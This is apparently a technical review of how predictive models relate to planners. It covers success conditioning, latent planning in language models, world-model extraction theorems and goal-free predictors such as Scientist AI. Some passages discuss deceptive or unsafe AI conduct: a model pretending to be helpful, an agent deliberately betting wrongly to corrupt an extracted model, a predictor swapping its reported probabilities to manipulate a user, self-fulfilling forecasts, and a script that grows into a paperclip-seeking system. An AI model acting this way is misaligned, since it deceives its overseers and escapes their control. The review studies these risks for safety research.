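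Suppose the menu has only one dish, and the two dishes are equally likely at first. Staff name the right dish 95 per cent of the time and customers 80 per cent of the time. The model guesses "cheeseburgers" at random and the customer says "tacos". The odds that the dish is cheeseburgers are then

if the model's words count as evidence: (0.95 / 0.05) × (0.2 / 0.8) = 4.75

if they count as an intervention: 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25

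The first calculation gives cheeseburgers a probability of 83 per cent and the second gives 20 per cent. The first calculation is right when the model reads a conversation between a customer and a staff member who has seen the menu, but wrong when the model made up the first answer itself.

Ortega and colleagues point out that choosing a goal is also an action. In ordinary text, the title of a paper about a drug that cures a disease is evidence about the drug. If an engineer types that title into a prompt, it provides no evidence about the drug, but the model may still write as if the drug works.

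Ortega and colleagues propose a training method called *counterfactual teaching*. The model acts, and an expert who knows the hidden facts then shows what they would have done instead. Training raises the probability of the expert's action, but the conversation continues from the model's action, so the model learns what an expert would do after a mistake the expert didn't make. The method requires an expert during training. Ortega and colleagues explain that recordings of experts are not enough unless the engineer makes assumptions about what those experts knew.

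Feedback from the environment can take the expert's place. Douglas and colleagues trained a small transformer on games in which experts opened a 15-switch padlock. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, and the other five varied. The experts knew the code and always succeeded, so the model learned to predict success after its own guesses too. The researchers then trained it on its own attempts, with the failures marked. A measure of the error in its predictions of success fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent, so the extra training mainly improved its forecasts.

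### Expecting to play badly later

A model may also choose actions as if a weaker agent will take over afterwards. Douglas and colleagues call this *predictor-policy incoherence*. In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Choosing three diamonds always earns a reward of 1. Starting with a heart earns it half the time, whatever the player chooses later, and every other sequence earns nothing.

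Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random. Those who start with a diamond win only a quarter of the time, because they usually play a heart later. Only a third of winners started with a diamond, so a model conditioned on winning starts with one a third of the time, although it would play the next two rounds perfectly if it did. Longer plans make that first diamond rarer. If a player needed ten diamonds in a row, the model would start with one only about 0.4 per cent of the time.

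The error comes from the behaviour prior, and retraining the model on its own successful games changes that prior:

| Times conditioned on winning | Probability of starting with a diamond | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random play) | 0.50 | 38% |
| 1 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 83% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 90% |

The first round makes the best opening less likely, but it also teaches the model to finish well after that opening. In later rounds, the model learns from games in which that opening always wins.

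Douglas and colleagues measure the incoherence of a policy π as

incoherence(π) = Σ over states of D( π given success ‖ π )

They prove that repeated conditioning brings this to zero and makes the policy optimal in the limit. The theorem covers tasks with finitely many states, actions and steps, and with a yes-or-no reward at the end. It assumes every update is exact and the first policy gives every action some chance of being tried. The theorem resembles the convergence result of Štrupl and colleagues for repeated imitation of successes.

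They also tested retraining on noughts and crosses. The researchers trained a model with 2.7 million parameters on all 255,168 possible games, then conditioned it on winning against an opponent that moved at random. Two rounds of training on its own games raised its average score when moving first from 0.71 to 0.83, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. But its incoherence, measured as the divergence between its play with and without the condition, didn't fall steadily. It went from 4.5 to 4.0 and then to 4.6. The theory guarantees a fall only in the limit.

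A model benefits from training on its own outputs only if it also learns what those outputs led to. Ortega and colleagues warn that if generated text is simply added to the training data, the model will confirm its own errors. Hubinger and colleagues argue that training on its own outputs also makes a model more likely to predict text that an AI would write and to produce self-fulfilling forecasts. Training a predictor to be a competent agent can therefore undermine the reason for using a predictor.

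### After reinforcement learning

Developers now use reinforcement learning to turn language models into assistants and agents. *Conditioning Predictive Models* asked whether the resulting model is still a predictor conditioned on something. In theory it can be, since fine-tuning with a KL penalty approaches a Bayesian update of the original model. But models trained this way often lose more variety than the exact update would remove. Even if the model is still a conditioned predictor, the reward may not determine what it is conditioned on. A model could score highly for helpfulness by predicting a helpful AI or by predicting an AI that is pretending to be helpful.

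The theorem of Douglas and colleagues suggests that the description also becomes less informative as training continues. Each round still conditions on success, but the behaviour prior is increasingly the model's own behaviour. In the limit, the policy is optimal regardless of the first policy, as long as the first policy tried every action. Without a penalty, long training therefore may not keep the model close to human text.

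Experiments support the view that moderate fine-tuning mostly strengthens abilities a model already has. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) compared the original Gemma-2-2B with a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. On programming tasks that the fine-tuned version could solve, the original model also planned ahead, but less effectively. The comparison used simple programs and a model with only 2 billion parameters, so it provides little evidence about agents trained for a long time with reinforcement learning.

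### Looking ahead while predicting the next word

Predicting the next word can itself require planning. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the later word "accountant". An exact predictor takes all such continuations into account:

P(next word | prompt) = Σ over continuations of P(next word | continuation) × P(continuation | prompt)

*Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (Yan, Zhu and Sanborn, 2026) cites a theoretical result that next-word training is equivalent to training on whole sequences. But this result describes the correct predictions, not how a real network computes them.

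In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say that a model plans only if its internal representation of a later word causes it both to write that word and to choose earlier words that lead up to it. They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Where "an" was correct, the two smallest models always wrote "a", while the largest wrote "an" more than 80 per cent of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the representation of words such as "accountant", the models became less likely to write "an". Amplifying it corrected many of the middle-sized models' mistakes.

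Rhymes require planning over a longer distance. In an earlier study, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Representations of "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before the model started the second line. It normally ended that line with "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed that representation, it wrote a different line ending in "habit". Nainani and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B also completed the rhyme with "habit", but chose the word only when it reached the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen found that their Qwen models, when writing couplets, did little planning of the words before the rhyme.

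The same small Gemma model did plan in some programs. In one, it had to sort a list by the second item of each entry. It wrote a comma partly because of a "1" that the code would need eight tokens later. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the representation of the "1", the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed.

A future word may be readable from a model's internal state even if the model doesn't use that information. Ma and Rui (*Where's the Plan?*, 2026) could predict the coming rhyme from the internal state at the line break in the larger models of three families. They then replaced that state with one from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the rhyme in 63 per cent of attempts at the most effective layer. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it had almost no effect, because those models kept attending to the last word of the first line.

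Other results disagree about how common planning is. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that pushing the internal states of 23 open models towards a rhyme changed both the rhyme and the words before it. This shows that the models can lead up to a given word, but not that they usually choose one in advance. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) argues that future words can be read from Gemma 2's internal state mainly because nearby words need similar information. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models looked only a few tokens ahead in artificial grammars but prepared for later steps when finding paths. Ordinary next-word training also seems to leave room for improvement, since models in *Thinking into the Future* (2026) did better at Sudoku when they also learned to run their internal states forward before writing.

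Yan and colleagues suggest that planning gets stronger as a model reads more of its own text. They asked two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, for a list of 60 random heights. As the list grew, the models' internal state predicted later numbers much better, eventually explaining about 80 per cent of their variation in one model and nearly all of it in the other. But the numbers may simply have become more regular. Hanna and Ameisen raise this objection to such tests in general, because anyone can predict the later terms of 2, 4, 6 even if the writer hasn't planned them.

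Most of these experiments used open models far smaller than today's best systems, and planning generally increased with size, so they don't show how far ahead the best systems plan. Those systems can also write out their reasoning before they act, so people can read and change part of the plan. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a test in which researchers stopped an agent partway through its reasoning and added a sentence saying that its second choice of action was correct. This shifted the agent towards that action, while a neutral sentence of similar form did not have the same effect. A predictor that treats earlier text as evidence would respond this way, but so would a careful planner that had just noticed an objection. The sentence had less effect when it was added later in the reasoning, when the agent was usually more confident of its choice.

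## Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

A planner turns a world model and a goal into a policy. An observer can try to do the reverse and infer a world model from an agent's choices. Suppose a newcomer to the commuter's town knows that the commuter cares only about arriving on time. If the commuter always cycles, the newcomer can infer that the bicycle is at least as punctual as the bus. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) proves that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, an observer can use its choices to estimate every transition probability in its environment to within a known error.

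Planning, inverse reinforcement learning and this kind of extraction each take two of the same three things and recover the missing one:

| Problem | Given | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | World model and goal | Policy |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | World model and policy | Goal |
| World-model extraction | Policy and goals | World model |

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is a method for inferring what an agent wants from what it does. If a newcomer knows that the bicycle is more punctual but sees the commuter take the bus, the newcomer can infer that the commuter also wants something else, such as staying dry. The same actions can be best for many goals, so an observer may need to know the agent's best policy in several environments to identify its goal. Similarly, the same action can be best for one goal in many environments, so extracting a world model requires the agent's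 policy for several goals.

### What the theorem assumes

The environment must have finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities. The agent must see the state exactly and be able to get from any state to any other eventually. Because of this last condition, the theorem doesn't cover irreversible accidents, such as a robot breaking or trapping itself.

The agent's policy must take a goal as an input, like the policies learned by relabelled imitation. It must be deterministic, although it can depend on everything that has happened so far. Richens and colleagues write the goals in *linear temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. Each step of a goal specifies a state or action that must occur now, next or eventually. A goal can chain several steps and include alternatives. For example, a cleaning robot might have to clean the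 kitchen and then the living room, or the living room and then the kitchen, before returning to its charger. The *depth* of a goal is the number of steps in its longest chain.

The agent can be imperfect, but its chance of reaching each goal up to a given depth must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. If δ is 0.1 and the best policy reaches a goal 80 per cent of the time, the agent must reach it at least 72 per cent of the time.

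### Offering the agent a bet

Suppose a delivery robot works in a building with a sticky door, which opens on 30 per cent of pushes. An observer who doesn't know this figure gives the robot a goal with two alternatives:

- Turn left now, then push the door on ten separate occasions, with the door opening at most k times.
- Turn right now, then push the door on ten separate occasions, with the door opening more than k times.

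The robot has no deadline and can always get back to the door, so its chance of success depends only on how often the door opens. Its first turn is therefore a bet on that number. The observer asks about each k in turn and records only the first turn:

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Best first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% | Right |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Right |
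| 2 | 38% | 62% | Right |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Left |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Left |

A perfect robot switches at k = 3, so the observer estimates the probability as 3/10, or 0.3. The robot would switch at 3 for any true probability between about 0.26 and 0.36, and more pushes would narrow this range. The observer never has to watch the door. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and possible next state gives the whole world model.

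An imperfect robot may switch at the wrong place, but not by much. If δ is 0.4, the robot can turn left at k = 2, because 38 per cent is more than 0.6 times 62 per cent. It can't turn right at k = 3, because 35 per cent is less than 0.6 times 65 per cent. In general, let X be the number of successes in n tries, p the true probability and k* the place where the agent switches. Then

P(X ≤ k*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) and P(X ≥ k*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ)

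With δ = 0, both right-hand sides are one half, so k* is a median of X. A larger δ lets k* move away from the median, but both tails must keep a substantial probability. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much probability can lie far from an average, then gives

| k*/n − p | ≤ √( p(1 − p) / (n(1 − δ)) )

Each try adds two steps to the goal, so n tries need a depth of 2n + 1. For the sticky door with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.15 with 10 tries and 0.015 with 1,000. When δ is very small and n is large, the error shrinks faster, as δ/√n plus a term in 1/n.

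### Agents that fail some goals

Richens and colleagues tested the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount of training, and used a simpler kind of bet to extract each agent's model. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities:

| Training steps | Bets of up to 10 tries | Up to 50 | Up to 600 |
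|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed some goals completely, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to these estimates. The estimates still became more accurate as the agents became more capable. Richens and colleagues measured capability by the length of the goals an agent could handle at a given average failure rate, and the error fell roughly as one over the square root of that length. For any one agent, bets longer than about 50 tries improved the estimates very little, probably because the shorter bets had already revealed most of what the agent had learned.

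These agents planned with an explicit world model learned from their training data. The extraction procedure used only their choices, so the experiment is good evidence that the procedure works. But the experiment doesn't test whether an agent built without a world model acquires one.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, later proved that a low average failure rate is enough, even if the agent chooses partly at random. One version of the bound is

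average error ≤ 1.73/√n + 1.5 × average failure rate + a term in 1/n

The middle term doesn't shrink as n grows. An agent can have a low average failure rate and still be completely wrong about a few transitions, and longer bets won't correct those mistakes.

### Short-sighted agents

The theorem applies only when the agent's goals take several steps. Richens and colleagues also proved that an observer can't recover a model from an agent that is optimal only for *myopic* goals, which it must achieve immediately after its first action. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to achieve the goal, but not how likely that action is to succeed.

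If all actions in an environment have the same effect, every choice is optimal for a myopic goal, whatever the transition probabilities are. Any choices the observer sees could therefore have come from such an environment, so any single transition probability could be anything from 0 to 1. The newcomer has the same problem, because the commuter's choice of the bicycle would make sense whether the punctuality rates were 0.8 and 0.4 or 0.08 and 0.04.

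A one-step choice can reveal a probability if one of the options has known odds. In the two-action example, suppose an observer knows that the agent maximizes expected return, and knows the gamble's payoffs but not its chance of winning, p. The gamble's expected return is 5p − (1 − p) = 6p − 1. If the observer varies the safe payoff and the agent switches between the two actions at −0.4, then 6p − 1 = −0.4, so p must be 0.1. The long bets on the sticky door don't need an option with known odds, because the robot compares two outcomes of the same series of pushes.

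### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby made what appears to be the same claim, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Their *good regulator theorem* concerns a controller that keeps a system as predictable as possible by minimizing its entropy. Richens and colleagues explain that, under several strong assumptions, the theorem shows only that such a controller must have a deterministic policy. Conant and Ashby count the policy itself as the model because it assigns an action to each state.

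A policy can meet this standard without containing any information about its surroundings. Suppose the water in a tank stays level as long as a valve is shut. A controller that always keeps the valve shut is a perfect regulator, so it counts as a model of the tank. But it takes the same action in every state, and nobody could use it to predict what would happen if the valve opened. The newer theorem avoids this problem by requiring the observer to recover numbers that predict the environment.

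Badly chosen goals can bring the problem back. If "more than k" were almost always the right bet, an agent could do well by always choosing it. Nayebi's results for agents with incomplete information therefore assume that each answer is clearly right in a reasonable share of cases.

### Random policies and fewer goals

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomize their choices. The observer looks for the point where the agent becomes more likely to turn left than right. This requires δ to be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin for every bet achieves at least half the best success rate while revealing nothing. The error still falls as 1/√n, but the bound is looser. For the sticky door with δ = 0.1 and 1,000 tries, the bound rises from 0.015 to 0.020.

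For deterministic agents, Cifuentes also greatly reduced the number of goals. In the formal language, "at most three openings in ten pushes" is a list of 176 possible sequences of openings and failures, and the full bet lists all 1,024. Cifuentes replaces this bet with a choice between two sequences. In one, the door opens r times in a row, and in the other, it stays shut s times in a row. A perfect robot compares their probabilities, p^r and (1 − p)^s.

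With the sticky door, the robot would bet on three failures in a row (probability 0.34) rather than one opening (0.30), but on one opening rather than four failures in a row (0.24). These two choices alone put p between about 0.28 and 0.32. For any fixed δ below one half, the error falls in proportion to log n / n. The number of goals the proof uses grows linearly with n, while the number of possible goals of depth n grows doubly exponentially.

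### When the agent cannot see the state

Cifuentes also proved that the theorem for random policies holds when the agent sees only part of the state, or none of it. A blind agent can't know where it is, but the goals have no deadline, so by moving at random it will eventually reach the door and push it enough times. Only the first decision matters, and for that the agent needs to know how often the door opens.

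Cifuentes points out that the result depends on stating the goals in terms of true states, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, a blind agent could be optimal while knowing nothing about the environment. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false, because moving at random would no longer be optimal.

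Nayebi avoids the first problem by asking about future observations. He gives the agent a series of actions and has it bet on whether a certain observation will follow. A bet at even odds shows only whether the agent should consider the observation more likely than not, and Nayebi proves that such bets can't recover the probabilities in general. The probabilities can be recovered if the agent instead chooses between betting on the observation and entering lotteries with known odds, by the same reasoning as varying the safe payoff in the two-action example. With a perfect agent and ten lotteries whose winning probabilities are evenly spaced, the typical error is at most 0.05.

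These agents also need memory. Suppose two buildings have doors that look the same, but they open on 75 per cent of pushes in one building and 25 per cent in the other. A robot has to bet on whether a door will open. If it forgets which building it is in, it must bet the same way in both. Its average success rate is then 50 per cent, while a robot that remembers can achieve 75 per cent. An agent with a low failure rate must therefore remember enough to distinguish situations in which different bets are clearly right.

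### What the choices reveal about the agent

The theorem shows that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct the environment, but not that the agent uses this information to plan, as Richens and colleagues say. An enormous table that listed the right first turn for every bet would pass the test without ever predicting a next state or comparing two plans. "Contain", the word in Cifuentes's title, therefore describes the result better than "need".

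The recovered model also describes the real environment, which may differ from what the agent believes. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure recovers the agent's own model if its choices are nearly optimal according to that model. This version applies to agents with mistaken beliefs, but it assumes that the agent has a world model. The procedure can also miss an accurate model if the agent plans so badly that its choices don't reveal it.

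Under the theorem's assumptions, the recovered transition probabilities describe the effects of taking actions, which is what a planner needs. Nayebi proves that even perfect knowledge of these probabilities is generally not enough to determine what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently. The probabilities also don't show which parts of a state cause which others at the same moment. Richens and Everitt had shown earlier that an agent must learn more of this causal structure to adapt to a wide range of changes in its environment.

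### How general the agent has to be

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, accept the theorem but find its goals unnatural, and point out that success at them is equivalent to modelling the individual transition probabilities. This is a serious criticism because the bets effectively test the agent's estimates of those probabilities, which makes it less surprising that an agent that does well at them has modelled the probabilities.

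In the original paper, Richens and colleagues pointed out that engineers often use linear temporal logic to give instructions to robots, and that some recent agents could follow new instructions of this kind without further training. They also noted that the proof uses only a small subset of the goals they assume. This makes the theorem apply to more agents, but the subset consists of exactly the bets that Harwood and colleagues object to, and a robot could be excellent at delivering parcels while being very bad at betting on doors.

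Harwood and colleagues instead asked how much an observer can learn from an agent that is optimal for just one reward function. They assume that the observer starts with no idea of the transition probabilities, that rewards depend only on states, and that the policy is deterministic and has no memory. Whatever the reward function, as long as it isn't constant, the policy then provides exactly

number of states × log₂(number of actions) bits

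about the environment. The proof is a counting argument. With 20 states and 5 actions there are 5²⁰ possible policies. Relabelling the actions turns an environment where one policy is best into an environment where another is best, so each policy is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. Learning which one is optimal therefore rules out all but one part in 5²⁰, which is worth about 46 bits. The environment has 1,900 independent transition probabilities, so the observer learns very little about most of them.

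This formula also covers some agents that look only one step ahead, as long as they could start in any state. It is consistent with the theorem on myopic goals because comparing two actions makes some environments less likely without limiting any single probability.

Most useful agents probably fall between these extremes. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici et al., 2026) proves that an agent that can carry out a set of basic instructions across many tasks must have a partial world model. For a robot arm, one such instruction might be to pick up any block that has nothing on top of it. The model covers the situations and actions that those instructions involve, but need not cover anything else.

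### Using the extracted model

Richens and colleagues conclude that any general agent must learn a world model, whether or not its designers include one. This follows from the theorem for agents that are general as they define the term. They also hope that extracting the model will make such agents safer. Several safety proposals require an accurate model of the environment to check an agent's plans, and that model may be harder to build than a capable agent. The theorem suggests extracting the model from the agent instead, and the model would become more accurate as the agent got better at long tasks.

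The procedure would need to become far more efficient to work in large environments. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, and the observer must ask several questions about each. With a million states and the same 5 actions, there would be 5 trillion. The observer also needs a list of the states before asking anything, and must know that the agent is good at the bets. If an agent deliberately bet wrongly, the observer would recover a false model, and the theorem's error bound would no longer apply.

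## What the ten cases share and where they differ

In nine of the ten cases, someone turns predictions into actions. In the last, an observer turns an agent's choices into predictions.

| Case | Conditioned on or queried | Held fixed | Source of the goal | Where the search happens | Is chance handled correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimality variables | Every step being "optimal" | The dynamics, but only in Levine's repaired version | Designer's reward | Messages passed backward from the last step | Only with fixed dynamics |
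| Planning as its own type of inference | High return under the best policy | The dynamics, as λ approaches 0 | Designer's reward | Message passing | If λ is small enough |
| Active inference | Preferred observations | The agent's model of the dynamics | Goal distribution in the agent's model | Scoring of possible plans | Nearly, but unpredictable outcomes get a small bonus |
| Hindsight relabelling | A place reached later | The recorded attempts | User | Training | Not reliably |
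| Decision Transformer | A target return | The recorded attempts | User | Training | Only for returns the agent can reliably achieve |
| Success conditioning | Success of past attempts | The rule for what counts as success | Engineer | Repeated attempts and retraining | If success faithfully measures return |
| Diffuser | A high return or a final state | The trained network | Return estimator or user | Denoising, sometimes with tree search | Not if guidance is exact |
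| Best-of-n and quantilizers | A high score | The distribution that supplies the samples | Scorer | Sampling and ranking | If scores are average returns, not single outcomes |
| Language-model prompts | Text in the prompt | The trained model | Prompt writer | Training, internal calculations and written reasoning | Not reliably, because the model's own words can count as evidence |
| World-model extraction | An agent's choices between bets | The agent's policy | Observer | The agent's training or planning | Yes, if the agent is good at the bets |

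In every case, somebody has to supply a goal as well as the predictions, even in active inference, where one model contains both. The cases differ most in when the search happens. With best-of-n sampling, much of it happens after training. A user of Decision Transformer only specifies a desired return, but the people or programs that produced the training records had already tried many ways of acting. A system that does little work when it acts may therefore still depend on a lot of earlier planning.

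Most of the failures with chance are forms of optimism about luck.

### Three meanings of "interchangeable"

The weakest claim is that prediction and control problems have solutions of the same mathematical form. In Kalman's duality, one equation describes both a filter and a controller, but for two different systems. Todorov's control problems and fine-tuning with a KL penalty are closer matches, because there the inference and the plan concern the same system.

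In another of Zhu's examples, a program writes out each recorded episode as a goal, an observation, an action, the next observation, and so on. A network trained to predict the next item learns a policy when that item is an action and a world model when it is an observation. If the program instead puts each new observation before the action that led to it, the same training produces a predictor of the future and an inverse dynamics model. Both orders describe the same joint distribution.

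A stronger claim is that a solver for one task can also solve the other, which computer scientists call a *reduction*. Inference methods produce the plans in the block-stacking, Diffuser and rejection-sampling cases. The extraction theorem of Richens and colleagues shows the reverse, getting predictions from an agent that can plan. A reduction can be correct and still take too long to be useful, as when a filter has to run until a one-in-a-trillion event occurs.

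The strongest claim is that the systems would act the same way when run, and few of the cases support it. Repeated success conditioning supports it in the limit, if the first policy tried every action. But in the two-action example, plain conditioning usually gambles, while a planner that maximizes expected return never does. And a predictor has no effect on the world if nobody uses its forecasts, even if its formula closely resembles a planner's.

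### Asking about each action

The simplest way to turn a predictor into a planner doesn't condition on success at all. At each step, a program asks how likely success is if the agent takes each available action, then takes the action with the highest answer:

chosen action = the a that maximizes P(success | history, do(a))

If rewards vary, the program asks for the expected return instead. In the two-action example, the answers are −0.4 for the gamble and 1 for the safe action, so the program plays safe. This avoids optimism about luck because the predictor has to estimate the outcome instead of being told it, so the gamble still wins only one time in ten. (Asking for the average exponential of the payoff would bring the error back.)

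The program also ignores past habits, so it would make the robot that usually flicked the puck push it every time.

The questions have to be about interventions, or the predictor can make the same mistake as in the example of the prize and the frog. A video predictor that takes no action as input can't be used to answer them, and Zhu warns that the agent may be unable to bring about some of the predicted futures.

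The number of queries depends on what each question assumes about later actions. With k actions and T steps, the counts are:

| What each query specifies | Number of queries | With 5 actions and 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| The next action, with old habits afterwards | k × T | 100 |
| The next 4 actions, planned again after each step | up to k⁴ × T | up to 12,500 |
| The whole sequence, chosen in advance | k^T | about 95 trillion |
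| The next action in each of N states, working backward from the last step | N × k × T | 2,000 with 20 states |

The version that needs the least computation can be short-sighted. In the game of diamonds and hearts that Douglas and colleagues describe, the program starts with a heart because random play wins more often after a heart than after a diamond. It therefore wins half its games, using six queries per game, although playing three diamonds would win every time.

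Querying the predictor about all eight sequences would find the winning one. Six queries would also be enough if the predictor took into account that the same program would make the later choices, because its prediction for a first diamond would then be 100 per cent. But to make that prediction, it has to work out the later choices, so it does some of the planning.

The program also chooses actions based on whatever the predictor measures, which may not be what the user wants. *Conditioning Predictive Models* discusses a predictor that forecasts only what a camera will show. Its forecast could be the same whether a diamond stays in its vault or a thief takes it and puts a screen in front of the camera. If a program used such a predictor to choose the action that led to the largest number of happy people, it might choose one that only made people look happy on camera.

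### The argument that the boundary is thin

The forum essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* argues that little separates a predictor from a planner, since a few lines of code can turn the first into the second. It tells a story about a text predictor that has no memory and no wants. A user asks it for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, it writes a short script that would query the same model for a list of ideas, query it again for code to carry out each idea, and run all the code. With ten ideas, that would take 11 queries.

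To write this script, the model only has to predict what a capable, helpful assistant would say. It doesn't need a hidden motive. The essay then describes what might happen if the user ran the script. Some of the generated programs could add a timer, error handling or a shared database, and later queries could build on these. A large system devoted to paperclips would grow around the model while the model stayed the same. Forbidding the model to call itself wouldn't help much, because it could suggest calling another model.

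The story in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* shows how a predictor could become part of an agent, but not how likely the later steps are. The essay admits that the generated code might simply crash because of errors. A commenter also objected to the idea that agency is independent of optimization power, calling it false under any reasonable definition of the two.

The story also contains a good argument for the other side. The user reads the script and decides not to run it, and the model does nothing to prevent this. The essay acknowledges that refusing would be harder if an intelligent agent were trying to get the script run.

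### Predictors without goals of their own

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI that would predict without having goals. One part would generate theories to explain the data. Another would estimate the probability of an answer to a question by averaging over those theories.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?* describes three components of agency, each a matter of degree: intelligence, *affordances* (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and its only action would be to output probabilities. The paper defines a goal-directed system as one that prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. A classifier trained only to fit its data has no such preference, but one that artificially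 gives one class twice the weight of another does.

Bengio and colleagues also explain how someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent. A program could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to achieve a goal, carry out the answers, and include new observations in later questions. Both sides therefore accept that the conversion is possible, but they disagree about how much safer Scientist AI is because someone has to convert it first.

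In a forum discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one commenter argued that the paper separates predictors from agents too sharply. A model that grades chess moves is only a classifier, the commenter said, but the same model becomes a chess player if someone labels its outputs as moves. A defender of the paper replied that an honest predictor's answers depend on what is true, whatever people do with them, while an agent chooses its outputs for their effects.

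In the case of the robot and the puck, a predictor that reports its actual estimates gives a 0.9 probability that a push will get the puck to the mark and a 0.3 probability for a flick. A user who wants the puck to miss can use the same report to choose the flick. A system whose goal was to get the puck to the mark, and which could identify this user's aim, would swap the two numbers so that the user would choose the push.

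This reply is strong but has limits. The defender set aside self-fulfilling forecasts and agreed that a feedback loop around a predictor could produce a dangerous agent. Another commenter, who knew of no way to calculate the net effect, suggested that a less agentic system might need more computing power to reach the same ability, and that the extra power might itself make agency more likely.

Some forum writers call a predictor *goal agnostic* if it has no preferences about the outside world until a prompt supplies them. Training rewards such a system for *conditionalization*, which means predicting correctly from a given condition. It should predict strong moves if the prompt describes a grandmaster's game and weak moves if it describes a beginner's, but neither prompt gives it a lasting preference for winning.

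Self-fulfilling forecasts are a problem here too, because a system with several to choose from could pick the one it prefers. One proposed remedy is for the system to give the forecast it would give if its output had no influence, but the writer who suggested this later doubted that it was the right definition.

Bengio has since founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to develop Scientist AI. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues gave a formal argument for the predictor's safety. Its training data would distinguish "someone wrote X" from "X is true", so that a person's stated goal would be evidence about that person and not something to imitate. Training would use a fixed dataset, with no reward for the effects of its answers. For harms that require many coordinated errors, or very large ones, they prove a bound:

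probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialized predictors are grouped by training loss. C is the most that training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small, since dangerous predictors need a rare pattern of errors and training does not directly reward that pattern. The bound is only as convincing as those arguments, and LawZero has proposed experiments to test the assumptions.

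The theorem doesn't cover a program that uses the predictor to choose actions. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse, honest mistakes and the safety of agents built on the predictor. LawZero is currently researching such agents, according to its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026).

The design already includes a restricted version of the planning program, called a *guardrail*. It uses the predictor to estimate how likely an action is to cause harm, and blocks the action if the risk is too far above the risk of doing nothing. The guardrail queries the predictor in the same kind of way as the planning program, but it can only block actions, so another system has to propose them.

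Scientist AI is still under development. The 2026 paper specifies what the labelling of the training data must achieve, but gives no complete algorithm for it. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the main components at scale. In September, Fortin (2026) reported in *ALL IN 2026* that Canada and Germany would give LawZero up to 300 million dollars.

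### Measuring goal-directedness by degree

Some researchers measure how well a goal explains a system's behaviour instead of deciding whether the system is an agent. In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Orseau and colleagues describe a system either as a *device*, which follows a rule from inputs to outputs, or as an *agent*, which optimizes a function. They then use Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each kind of description from the observed behaviour.

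Suppose a robot moves towards a cup from ten unfamiliar positions and has four possible moves each time. If the agent description gives each observed move a probability of 0.9 and the device description gives it 0.25, the evidence favours the agent description by 3.6¹⁰, or about 370,000 to 1. The final probability of each description also depends on how likely the observer thought it was at the start.

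MacDermott and colleagues propose *maximum-entropy goal-directedness* in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). It measures how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. The observer uses the soft policies of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, at whichever temperature fits best. For one decision with n actions, the score in bits is

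score = log₂ n + max over temperatures of [ average of log₂ soft(a) ]

where soft(a) is the soft policy's probability for action a, and the average is over the system's actual choices. The table applies this to the two-action example:

| How the agent chooses | Probability of safe action | Score for high expected return | Score for winning 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain conditioning | 0.15 | 0 | 0.39 |
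| Soft policy with fixed dynamics | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Always safe | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

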